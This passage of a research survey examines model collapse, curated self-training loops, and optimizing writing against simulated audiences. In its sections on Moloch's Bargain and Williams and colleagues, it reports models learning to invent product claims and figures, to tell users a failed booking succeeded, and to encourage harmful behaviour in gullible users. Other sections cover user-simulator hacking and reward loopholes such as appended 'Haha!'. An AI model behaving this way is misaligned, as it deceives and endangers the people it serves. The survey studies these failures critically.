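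*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) reaches a less comfortable result for data with many categories. The paper notes that the ordinary distance between two distributions becomes misleading when there are many possible outcomes. If one model spreads its output evenly over half of 10,000 possible stories and another over the other half, they have no story in common, yet the ordinary distance between them is only 0.02. Under a distance that reflects this difference, the error is guaranteed to shrink like 1/n for n categories if the ratio of human to synthetic data grows slightly faster than n^2.5. The older analysis had suggested growth like n. The new condition is sufficient, so failing to meet it doesn't prove that collapse will happen.

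Fitting a bell curve to bell-curve data also avoids a problem with real generators, which can't represent their data exactly. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses image generators that receive a fixed share of fresh data at every round. It finds that the error from cutting short the process that turns noise into images is enough by itself to make them drift progressively from the real distribution. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues against judging safety by average error over many hypothetical runs, because developers carry out only one, and the variety in a single run can be certain to vanish.

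In these results, training only on the latest model's output is harmful, and keeping human data limits the harm. For stories and music, the most important harm is the loss of rare work, which these studies largely don't measure. The studies also don't include anyone choosing which outputs to keep. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human filtering to future work.

### When a judge chooses what the next model learns

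People already filter machine-made images before models train on them. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset consists of the pictures that users picked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when models train on such picks round after round.

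In their model, the generator produces K works, and the judge picks work x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is the judge's reward for it. The next generator learns the distribution of the picks perfectly. When K is very large, the new distribution is

p′(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) / E[e^r]

where p(x) is the old probability of x, and E[e^r] is the average of e^r over the old distribution, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. It is convenient to call e^r the weight. A work with twice the weight of another becomes twice as common relative to it in each round.

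Imagine that 50% of stories end hopefully, 30% are bittersweet and 20% are bleak. The judge's weights are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. The average weight is

0.5 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.06

so the share of hopeful endings after one round is 0.5 × 1.2 / 1.06, or 57%. Bittersweet endings fall to 28% and bleak ones to 15%. After ten rounds the shares are about 91%, 9% and 1%. No rare story has been lost by accident, and no model has made a fitting error.

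The same formula gives the gain in each round:

new average weight − old average weight = Var(weight) / (old average weight)

Selection can raise the average weight only while works differ in weight, and it gradually removes those differences. In the first round, the variance is 0.024 and the average rises by 0.023. After ten rounds the average has reached 1.18, but the variance has fallen to 0.004, so the average can rise little further. For smaller K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the gain is at least (K − 1)/K · Var(weight) / (highest possible weight). The average therefore approaches its maximum and the variance approaches zero.

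The variance can rise before it falls. In the burger example, heavy grill marks appeared in 1 ad in 200. If they make an ad 1.5 times as likely to be picked, they will appear in about half of all ads after 13 rounds. The variance in weight grows until then, and the ads become more alike only afterwards. The formula applies whatever the judge's reason for giving a high weight, so when the judge is a simulated audience, retraining amplifies its quirks as well as its sound preferences.

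In this model, t rounds of retraining produce the same distribution as one session of reinforcement learning from human feedback (the usual way to train chatbots on people's preferences) with the penalty for moving away from the original model set to 1/t. Many rounds of mild selection therefore have the same effect as one round of strong optimization, so everything about overoptimization also applies to the slow cultural loop, even if no one in it is trying to optimize anything.

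Ferbach and colleagues show that works with the same reward keep their relative proportions, so if setting doesn't affect a story's score, hopeful stories will go on being set in as many places as before. But it is hard to guarantee that a feature won't affect the score. In one experiment, the researchers trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories such as planes and cats. In each round they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. When the reward was the probability that a picture showed a plane, the generator was producing almost only planes within ten rounds. When the reward was a classifier's confidence in its choice of category, whatever that was, the proportions still became steadily more unequal, because some categories were easier for the classifier to recognize. A judge that rewards only clarity in stories could favour one genre in the same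 way.

### What fresh human work changes

Now let half of every round be new stories by people who still write the original mix of 50%, 30% and 20%. Selection pushes the machine-made half towards hopeful endings, and the human half pulls the total back. With human share f, an ending that people write with frequency h and to which the judge gives weight w settles at

share = f · h / (1 − (1 − f) · w/m)

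where m is the average weight once the mix has settled.

| Human share of each round | Hopeful | Bittersweet | Bleak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| 25% | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| 50% | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| All | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Bleak endings survive even when only a tenth of the data is fresh, but fresh data never fully restores the original mix. The judge shifts the mix in the same direction every round, and the mix settles where the fresh data offsets that shift. This differs from Turgeman and Tirer's bell curve, where a small share of real data eventually corrects every error.

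Ferbach and colleagues tested this with training data that was two-thirds real pictures and one-third selected ones. The ten categories stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Their proof that the mix stays near the original applies only when selected machine output makes up less than 1/K of the data, where K is the number of pictures users pick from. With four pictures, the limit is a quarter. The proof doesn't cover the half-and-half example, which stays close to the original mix because its weights are mild.

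A judge who wants to distort the result is harder to counter. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested an attacker who manipulated the selections, using the same picture collection, and found that adding a limited amount of real data was not enough to protect the generator.

Keeping old data limits the error that builds up by accident, but it only slows the effect of selection. Suppose the pool keeps all earlier stories, each round adds an equal-sized batch of selected machine stories, and people write nothing new. Each batch is a smaller part of the pool than the last, so the mix changes ever more slowly, and hopeful endings take tens of thousands of rounds to reach 91%. Their share keeps rising, though, whereas the error in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' straight-line example stays below a ceiling. If machine output instead grows so fast that each batch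 is as large as everything before it, hopeful endings reach 91% after about 20 rounds. How fast machine work is added therefore matters more in this example than whether the old data is kept.

### When people start to copy the winners

The table assumes that people go on writing as they always have. If they read mostly published winners, or write for editors who want more of them, the human half will drift too. Say that two-thirds of new human stories reproduce the mix of endings published in the previous round, and only one-third keeps to the original mix. The long-run result is the same as if the human share had been 25% instead of 50%, so hopeful endings settle at 66%. In general, if a fraction c of human work copies the published mix, a human share of f protects only as well as an independent share of

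f(1 − c) / (1 − fc)

When c is 8/9, half of all stories are still human, but they offer the protection of 10%, and bleak endings settle at 5%.

The outcome is worse if no group keeps to the old mix. Suppose humans write half of the stories in every round, and each time all of them move a tenth of the way from their current mix towards the published one. At first little seems to change, because the human half holds hopeful endings near 56% of the total. But that is still higher than the share in human stories, so writers move towards it and the total rises again. Hopeful endings reach about 91% after a little over a hundred rounds, compared with ten rounds when there is no human work, and they eventually take over completely.

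So the human share of the training data, which most of the theory tracks, can be falsely reassuring. A dataset could be half human-written yet contain hardly any independent work. The guarantees from Marchi and colleagues and from Turgeman and Tirer assume a fixed human distribution, so they can't rule this out. Labels that separate human from machine text would help against accidental loss but wouldn't solve this problem.

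### Assumptions that may fail

The example makes three assumptions about the judge, and each makes a large difference.

First, it assumes one shared taste. Suppose 55% of the public has the weights above and 45% has the opposite ones, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. If a publisher averages everybody's weights, they become 1.02, 1.00 and 0.98, and hopeful endings still take over, though slowly. If the publisher instead lets each group pick its own share of the list, hopeful endings can't take over. When nearly all stories are hopeful, bleak ones gain about 4% per round because the smaller group favors them. The outcome therefore depends on whether the publisher averages the minority's preferences into everyone else's or publishes works the minority chose. The raters may also be a narrow group. Ferbach and colleagues mention a collection of rated images whose documentation includes a warning that its raters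 lacked diversity. Theorists have begun to study judges with different tastes, as in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025).

Second, it leaves out any reward for novelty, though readers may tire of an ending they meet everywhere. If each ending's weight falls by its current share, so that a hopeful ending counts for 1.2 minus the proportion of stories that end hopefully, the mix settles at 53%, 33% and 13%, close to where it began, even with no new human work. A taste for novelty could therefore protect variety better than a 25% share of human stories. But this would only work if the judge also rewarded novelty, and a simulated audience can't do that if it rates each work by itself, with no record of what the public has been reading lately.

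Third, the judge is fixed, but companies regularly replace the models behind simulated audiences, and the new ones may have been trained on the winning works. If a model gives higher scores to what was common in its training data, the weight of hopeful endings would rise with their share and the process would speed up. If this effect were strong enough, an ending could win because it was common at the start, even if the first judge had scored another higher.

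The formula also cannot produce new endings, because it multiplies existing shares and a share of zero stays at zero. In the long run, selection finds the best-scoring work that the first generator could already produce. In reality, a generator's error or a writer's invention could introduce something new, which selection could then make common. The two mechanisms also interact in practice. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a result that biased selection of samples can speed up collapse. In the example, once bleak endings fall to 1%, a finite sample is much more likely to miss the rarer kinds of bleak ending.

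### Machine culture as a hypothesis

Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, propose studying these processes together as "machine culture". In their account, AI systems take part in all three steps of cultural change: generative models produce new works, recommender systems and chatbots pass on works and ideas, and ranking algorithms influence which of them become widespread. People in turn select among AI systems by rating answers during training and by choosing between products. Han and colleagues suggest that this feedback may make culture more uniform or entrench particular norms, and they name model collapse as one outcome to avoid. They present this as a research programme rather than a finding, with open questions about how curation affects diversity.

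In terms of the example, they propose that three quantities which the theory mostly treats separately depend on one another: the published mix, the mix that people write, and the weights by which judges choose. The theory of selection shows how the weights change the published mix, and the hypothesis adds that the published mix changes both the weights and what people write. The hypothesis could be wrong. People might keep writing as before whatever they read, or exposure to a style might lower its weight instead of raising it, which would protect variety. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure how people's choices and writing change after months with a particular mix, and compare the results with those for people who had a different mix.

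Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, argue by analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle that better instruments for describing a culture make its future harder to forecast. They describe AI models as both a mirror of culture, because researchers use them to measure tastes and meanings, and an engine of it, because the same models produce and spread new works. If a simulated audience correctly predicts that readers prefer hopeful endings, for example, and publishers act on the prediction, the readers it was modelled on will soon have read a different set of stories. Whether those readers then give hopeful endings more weight, less weight or the same weight is an empirical question that the analogy with physics can't settle.

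## Experiments that optimize content with simulated audiences

In theory, light optimization against a simulated audience should produce work that people like better, and heavier optimization may undo the gain. The clearest evidence from real people comes from light optimization, in which a program picks one of a few dozen messages or trains briefly on a simulated audience's choices.

### Choosing one message in thirty

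In *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models* (2023), Liu, Yen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 as both writer and audience. They gave it eight situations, including an airline's statement after a plane crash, a phone launch and a customer haggling over a vase. For each situation, GPT-4 proposed four pieces of advice, one of them deliberately unorthodox. It wrote three messages for each piece of advice and three for each pair, 30 in all. It then listed the people whose reactions mattered, gave each a weight, and compared the messages two at a time from each person's point of view. The message with the highest weighted total of wins was the simulated audience's pick.

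The researchers then asked 652 people in the UK to rate from 0 to 10 how well the messages would serve the speaker's goal.

| Situation | Average of the 30 messages | Simulated audience's pick | Pairs on which GPT-4 and people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane crash | 6.03 | 7.95 | 63% |
| Phone launch | 6.03 | 7.05 | 67% |
| Bargaining | 5.95 | 5.85 | 53% |
| Barista and customer | 4.08 | 5.40 | 64% |
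| Sharing secrets | 5.36 | 5.55 | 78% |
| Dating profile | 5.41 | 5.05 | 41% |
| White lie on a date | 6.75 | 6.70 | 43% |
| Marital argument | 6.18 | 7.80 | 65% |

The picks averaged 6.42, compared with 5.72 for all the messages. When GPT-4 simply wrote a message without any simulated audience, the average was 5.60, or 5.88 if it reasoned about the situation first. (The averages in the paper differ slightly because they count a second version of the bargaining scenario.)

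GPT-4's typical pick was about 0.9 standard deviations better than the average message, using the standard deviation of ratings within each situation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a perfect judge choosing the best of 30 messages would gain about 2 standard deviations. GPT-4 therefore captured a little over two-fifths of the available improvement, all of it from five of the eight situations. In the two dating situations, it agreed with people less often than random guessing would have.

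The selection failed in the bargaining scenario because GPT-4 favored messages that offered to promote the artisan's work on social media in return for a discount. People rated messages with this offer 5.56 on average, and the rest 6.20. The preference was therefore a quirk of the simulator, and 12 of the 30 messages included the offer. When the researchers removed those messages and ran the selection again, the new pick had a human rating of 6.60. But they only knew which idea to remove because they had already collected the human ratings.

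Choosing well also can't make up for poor candidates. In the barista scenario, the message the simulated audience picked scored 5.40. Messages that GPT-4 wrote when asked for encouragement instead of strategic advice averaged 5.84 without any selection.

### Training a writer on what twenty personas choose

Whereas Liu and colleagues left the writing model unchanged, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained it on the simulated audience's choices and looked for other changes as it became more successful. They used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source, which was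 a product description, a candidate's biography or an article. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 personas with short biographies. The paper's two examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered Shakespearean actor from *Galaxy Quest*, so the audience was not a representative sample of American shoppers and voters.

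1. The model writes two messages from the same source, reasoning before each one.
2. Every persona reads both messages, comments on them and chooses one.
3. The message that the majority chose becomes a training example, together with the reasoning that led to it. The other message is discarded.

This is *rejection fine-tuning*. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

L₁ = −E[log π(m* | a)]

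where a is the source, m* is the winning message with its reasoning, π is the probability that the model gives to it, and E is the average over the training examples. Reducing L₁ makes the model more likely to write messages like the winners.

El and Zou also tried a method they call *text feedback*, in which the model must predict what the personas said about the two messages as well:

L₂ = L₁ − λ · E[Σᵢ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)]

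Here tᵢ is persona i's comment, the sum runs over all 20 personas, and λ, set to 1, controls how much the comments count. A comment might show that a customer liked the mention of battery life but found the opening pushy, whereas a vote shows only which pitch won.

Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on the test sources. The table gives the *excess win rate*, the trained model's share of wins minus 50%.

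| Task | Model | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.08 | +0.52 |
| Sales | Llama | +6.26 | +5.93 |
| Elections | Qwen | +2.41 | +3.04 |
| Elections | Llama | +4.16 | +4.87 |
| Social media | Qwen | +5.44 | +7.51 |
| Social media | Llama | +2.82 | +2.43 |

Keeping the better of two messages is very light selection. If the audience judged consistently and the model learned to reproduce the winners perfectly, it would beat its untrained version two times in three, which is 16.7 percentage points above an even split. On the scale Gao and colleagues used for their overoptimization curves, picking the better of two gives d = 0.44, compared with 1.18 for the best of ten. El and Zou trained for only one pass through the data, so they probably tested the part of the curve where simulated score and human response still rise together.

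### More wins, and more false claims

To look for harmful changes, El and Zou gave GPT-4o each source and message with a yes-or-no question (which they call a "probe") about the message. The table shows the share of messages each probe flagged, with the relative change from the untrained model in brackets.

| Probe | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
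| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+13%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
| Populism (elections) | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+9%) |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| Disinformation (elections) | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
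| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| Disinformation (social media) | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |

In one example, the product description for a Garmin watch case didn't name the material, and neither did the untrained model's pitch. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch advertised "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, it advertised soft, flexible silicone. In another example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, but the post written after text feedback gave the number as 80.

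El and Zou conclude that competition for an audience pushes models towards deception, and they call this trade of honesty for success "Moloch's Bargain". Llama's social media posts are the exception, since they won more likes while inventing fewer figures. Qwen's sales pitches don't fit well either, because they had the largest relative rise in misrepresentation but won hardly any more customers.

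### What the headline figures hide

The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while text feedback raised them by 5.9% and 14.0%. The election claim combines different models as well as different methods. The 4.9% gain in vote share is Llama's after text feedback, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populism are Qwen's after rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. The mismatch can understate the harm as well as exaggerate it, since Llama's own disinformation rose by 26.2%. The social media figures all come from one model and method.

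"Increase in sales" is also misleading. Every simulated customer had to buy one of two products, so total sales couldn't change. The figure measures how often customers chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's.

The relative increases look less dramatic as counts. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation means about 27 flagged pitches in 1,024 instead of 23. El and Zou ran each probe three times and averaged the results, and the whole rise comes from one run. In the other two, the probe flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training. Qwen's 189% rise in social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much more reliable because all three runs gave nearly the same result.

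El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. The untrained models had not learned from either audience, so their rates should have been the same in both sets of results. But the disinformation probe flagged 7.78% of untrained Llama's posts in the first set and 5.86% in the second. After training, the rate fell to 5.53% in the first set and 5.66% in the second. Since a gap of almost two points can evidently appear without any training, Llama's apparent improvement in the first set is hard to interpret.

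Wins increased with the second audience too, but the harms increased less consistently. Misrepresentation and populism rose for both models under both methods, as they had with the first audience. This agreement is better evidence than any single small increase. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Qwen's social media disinformation still rose by 77% after text feedback, but it fell by 12% after rejection fine-tuning.

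The results also depend on what each probe checked. Both disinformation probes checked whether a message introduced numbers or quantitative claims that weren't in the source. That catches the two extra deaths in Quetta, but it would miss an invented quotation and would flag a correct number that the model had learned in training. The populism probe checked for phrases such as "take back", which a candidate might use honestly. The sales probe checked whether the pitch recommended, justified or minimized unfair or deceptive business practices. It didn't directly check product claims, such as whether a watch case is made of silicone, so the true number of false product claims could be higher or lower than the table suggests.

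### What the audience could not see

Whether a simulated audience punishes a false claim depends on what it is shown. The prompts in El and Zou's appendix give each persona its own biography and the two messages, but no product description, candidate's biography or news article. The simulated customers therefore couldn't check whether the watch case was made of silicone.

Besides withholding the facts, the prompts presented the two messages to customers as pitches for two different products, and to voters as pitches for two different candidates, although both messages described the same product or person. To a customer, one watch case was made of soft silicone and the other of some unspecified material. Choosing the silicone case was sensible, but the training then rewarded the model for inventing the silicone. An audience that saw the product description, or even just knew that both pitches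 were for the same case, might have treated the discrepancy as a warning.

The simulated customer also never received the product, so it couldn't return it, leave a bad review or avoid the seller next time. Even a modest number of returns could change the incentive. Suppose one pitch wins 56 of 100 sales and an honest one wins 44, solely because the first makes a false claim. If a fifth of the dishonest seller's buyers return the product, that seller keeps about 45 sales and has almost no advantage, even before the cost of handling returns. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, and they propose repeating the training with human feedback.

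In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that a similar blind spot in simulated users led a chatbot to lie. They trained the chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from these users, most of them played by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might not be such a good idea.

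### Did people prefer the trained pitches?

El and Zou tested one of their twelve combinations of task, model and method on people. For each of 49 products, they paired a pitch written by Llama after training on text feedback with one written before it. They recruited 40 people online, 38 of whom passed the attention checks, and asked which pitch would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost the same as the 55.9% among simulated customers.

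The close match is encouraging for the use of simulated audiences, but it is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.00016 implies. That calculation treats all 925 choices as independent, although about 19 people judged each pair and each person judged about 24 pairs. If choices about the same pair had a correlation of 0.1, the result would be about 2.3 standard errors from chance instead of 3.8. It would still favour the trained model, but a match to within half a point would be partly luck. People also only stated which of two texts they preferred, and did not spend any money.

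The false claims can't explain much of the gain unless the probe missed many of them. At the rate it found, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would contain a flagged misrepresentation, so people must have mostly liked something else, such as clearer structure or livelier wording. Mild optimization seems to have made the pitches more appealing to people and, in a few cases, less truthful, and nothing in the simulated audience discouraged the false claims.

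El and Zou point out that text feedback could be teaching the model the audience's style, since a simulated audience may favour writing that resembles its own. One of their additional tests is consistent with this. When they trained GPT-4o-mini, which also played the audience, text feedback generally did no better than rejection fine-tuning. A model that already writes like the audience would gain little from learning its style. El and Zou say that more tests are needed before drawing a conclusion. They could train this model only for the sales and social media tasks, because OpenAI's system rejected the election training job as unsafe.

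### Training against a predictable simulator

El and Zou trained briefly and measured the result once, so they couldn't see whether further training would eventually make things worse. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer reinforcement learning run. Its tasks involved using tools, such as booking business travel or changing an order in a database, and had nothing to do with cultural works. The study is relevant because the researchers trained the model by having it talk to one simulated user, then tested it on a different one.

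The simulated user was DeepSeek-V3.2, which made requests, answered questions and supplied missing details. The researchers compared two values of its *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words. At 0.1, the simulated user responded in nearly the same way each time it was in the same situation, while at 1.0 its responses varied much more.

The model trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards and improved faster. It also continued to do well in tests where DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user. But when GPT-4.1 played the user, the model's performance on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The model trained with the more varied user earned lower rewards in training, but its results with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other model.

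Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking". They think the first model learned to exploit DeepSeek's habits, perhaps by phrasing questions to draw out extra hints, but they infer this from the scores and don't identify the phrases. Some of Suh and colleagues' chatbots did well only with the simulator they had trained on, which suggests the same problem.

A story or advertisement is probably easier to over-fit than these tasks, because the simulated reader's opinion is itself the reward. In *LOGIGEN*, the simulated user influenced the conversation, but the reward depended on whether the database ended up in the right state, not on the user's opinion. Raising the simulator's temperature may also help less with taste, because it varies the wording without removing the underlying model's quirks. Zeng and colleagues also suggest using several different base models as simulators.

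An average rating can also hide harm to a small group of people. In a second task, Williams and colleagues' simulated users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. The researchers made some users gullible and had them reward encouragement, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage their harmful behaviour, while still treating everyone else properly. In a panel of 200, four such personas would barely affect the average rating. This risk matters most for personalized advertising, because a novel or a billboard is the same for everyone. The experiment doesn't measure how common such people are, since the researchers decided who was gullible and what they would reward.

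### Rewarding a predicted laugh

Humour is a hard test for an automated audience because a reply has to be both surprising and understandable. In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) wanted a chatbot that could be good-humoured in ordinary conversation. The chatbot, Qwen3-30B-A3B, talked to a larger model about office chores, such as sorting a supply closet, while the larger model sometimes teased, joked or complained. A third model, GLM-4.5-Air, served as the audience. It continued the conversation as the other participant after each of the chatbot's replies, and the chatbot's reward increased with the probability that this continuation would begin with laughter.

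Larson looked for ways to cheat this reward by adding short endings to replies in 500 conversations. "Okay." made almost no difference, while "Nice!" roughly tripled the predicted probability of laughter and "Haha!" multiplied it by nearly 600. (These figures are based on averages on a logarithmic scale, on which "Haha!" added 6.36.) The chatbot could also earn more reward if its partner had laughed earlier, because the audience model was then more likely to predict another laugh, whatever the chatbot had just said.

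To stop this, Larson removed both speakers' laughter from the copy of the conversation that the audience model received. This worked for the expressions on his list, including "lol" and "hahaha". Three emoji and the emoticon "xD" weren't on the list, and each still multiplied the probability of laughter by 80 to 270. It is unclear whether all these cues are simulator quirks in the strict sense. Television producers added laugh tracks to comedies for decades because they believed laughter is contagious, and Larson didn't test whether the cues amuse people.

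The trained chatbot never exploited the remaining loopholes. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model produces, and the most common of the four missing expressions appeared at most 15 times in 16,000 replies. With so few examples, 200 training steps may not have been enough to find a loophole. Longer training, or a chatbot that used more emoji to begin with, might have led to one.

But the chatbot didn't get much funnier either, even as scored by the audience model. On a laughter scale from 0 to 1, the final version improved by 0.009, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set in advance. Adding "Haha!" to a reply would have raised its score by about 0.35 before he closed that loophole. A combined score that also rewarded staying on topic and avoiding repetition rose from 0.65 to 0.74, so the training mainly improved those other qualities. No people rated the conversations.

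Larson also tried to reward surprise directly. He had a model predict an ordinary reply and a reply with a twist, then accepted only replies that were far from the first and closer to the second. The test accepted 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies whose words he had shuffled. A fluency check could detect the shuffled replies, but the combined test also rejected some of the witty ones, so he abandoned it.

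*HumorGen* (2026) uses a language-model judge more conventionally. Several personas write jokes for the same prompt, and the judge compares the jokes in pairs. The results give each joke an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players by whom they beat. A smaller model first learns to imitate the top-rated jokes, then trains on pairs of high-rated and low-rated jokes. The personas add variety, but a single judging procedure determines which kinds of jokes the smaller model learns to write. If the judge rates puns above deadpan humour, the smaller model will learn to write puns, even if many of the personas are deadpan.

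### Songs and learned listeners

Music generators usually train against a model that has learned to predict listeners' ratings. Such a model is closer to a grounded audience model than to a panel of prompted personas. MusicRL (2024) was an early large-scale example. According to the survey *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), MusicRL's developers collected a private set of real users' choices between pairs of clips, trained a preference model on those choices, and used the model's scores to fine-tune the generator MusicLM.

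*WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent version of the same approach. People compare generated songs separately for musicality, accuracy of the lyrics and fit with the user's request. Each kind of comparison trains its own reward model, with the loss

L = −E[log σ(R(a⁺) − R(a⁻))]

where a⁺ is the song that people preferred, a⁻ is the other song, R is the reward model's score, and σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. A difference of 0 means that either song is equally likely to win, and a difference of 2 gives the higher-scoring song an 88% chance.

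This formula can predict disagreement between listeners, but a generator trained on R may not preserve that disagreement in its output. Suppose 60% of listeners prefer ballads to techno and 40% prefer techno. The reward model minimizes its loss by scoring ballads about 0.4 higher, which correctly reproduces the 60% chance that a ballad wins. A generator that maximizes R will then write only ballads. The techno fans get none of the music they prefer, even though their choices influenced the scores and the reward model represents listeners' preferences correctly.

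Other systems learn from fewer human ratings, or from programs that predict them. *DRAGON* (2025) bases its reward on 2,301 ratings of 1,676 pieces of music, so a typical piece had one or two ratings. The ratings came from 63 people, whose tastes stood in for the public's. *DiffRhythm+* (2025) uses two existing programs that predict how listeners would rate a recording. It scores generated songs with these programs, pairs higher-scoring songs with lower-scoring ones, and keeps only pairs with a large enough difference in score. Dropping the close pairs removes some random error but not a bias that consistently produces large differences.

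Some preference-trained song generators learn something other than musical taste. *Towards Hallucination-Free Music* (2025) generated 86,746 songs, ranked them by how accurately the singing reproduced the lyrics, and used the resulting 25,459 pairs to train the generator to sing the right words. Lyric accuracy is easier to verify than musicality, but a clearly sung song with a dull melody could still score well, which is presumably one reason the researchers also asked ten professional annotators to rate the songs.

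All these rewards score a recording by itself. No known experiment has optimized songs against a society of agents, where simulated listeners could recommend a track, follow their friends' choices or grow tired of hearing it.

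## Do simulated audiences predict what real audiences do?

At the start of a revision loop, the simulated audience has to predict which of a few ordinary versions people would prefer. Some rounds later, it has to judge versions developed from the ones it preferred earlier, so its own errors have influenced the writing. Nearly all validation studies test only the first task, usually by having a model predict the result of a past experiment that a website ran on its visitors.

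### One model, asked and then trained

Upworthy, an American site known for viral stories, used to show visitors different headlines for the same article and count the clicks. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) uses results from a public archive of these tests. It covers January 2013 to April 2015, except for about six months when the site's random assignment was faulty. It compares only headlines that ran with the same image and opening paragraph, so a difference in clicks reflects the wording.

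Jung and An used experiments from before October 2014 for training and later ones for testing. From each later experiment, they took the two headlines whose click rates differed most clearly, provided the difference was statistically significant. This gave 2,892 pairs.

They then compared two uses of the same model, Alibaba's open Qwen3-8B. In the first, they asked it which of two headlines it would click in a social media feed. In the second, they fine-tuned it on the clicks, which made it a grounded audience model. During training, it saw up to eight headlines from one experiment, each with a letter, and gave every letter a probability. Training reduced the loss

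Σⱼ qⱼ log(qⱼ / pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the model's probability for headline j, and qⱼ is that headline's click rate divided by the sum of all the click rates. In one test pair, 1.20% of visitors clicked "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." Only 0.27% clicked a rival headline about Batman that ended in a question. In training, the targets for such a pair would be 82% and 18%. Qwen picked the Batman headline when asked, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but the trained Qwen picked the winner. (Jung and An chose this pair to illustrate the difference, so it isn't typical.)

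| Method | Share of the 2,892 pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked | 53.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, asked | 62.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, asked after seeing ten similar pairs with their results | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked once | 72.1% |
| A simple text classifier trained on clicks | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

More elaborate prompting didn't close the gap. On a subset of 600 pairs, Opus reached 73.7% with longer reasoning and a majority vote of five answers, and Sonnet reached 71.0% with a combination of eight personas. Jung and An gave the Claude models a slightly different task, asking which headline got the higher click rate, but the same question raised Qwen's score only to 57.0%. A model with 0.6 billion parameters beat every prompted model after training on clicks, so the prompted models mostly lacked information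 about Upworthy's readers, not general ability.

### How far 86.5% can be trusted

Choosing between two headlines with clearly different results is easier than judging versions in a revision loop. A third of the later experiments had no significant difference between headlines, so the test included no pairs from them. In a loop, the simulated audience also often has to find the best of several versions. When the trained Qwen ranked all the headlines in an experiment, about four on average, its top-ranked headline was the most-clicked one 46.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% for guessing. Some misses are unavoidable, because the headline with the most recorded clicks may have won by luck.

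The training and test data are more than a decade old and come from one English-language publisher whose readers mostly arrived through social media. An advertiser with no archive of its own can't assume the same accuracy. The 8B model's accuracy fell to 84.5% with half of the training data and to 77.8% with a random quarter.

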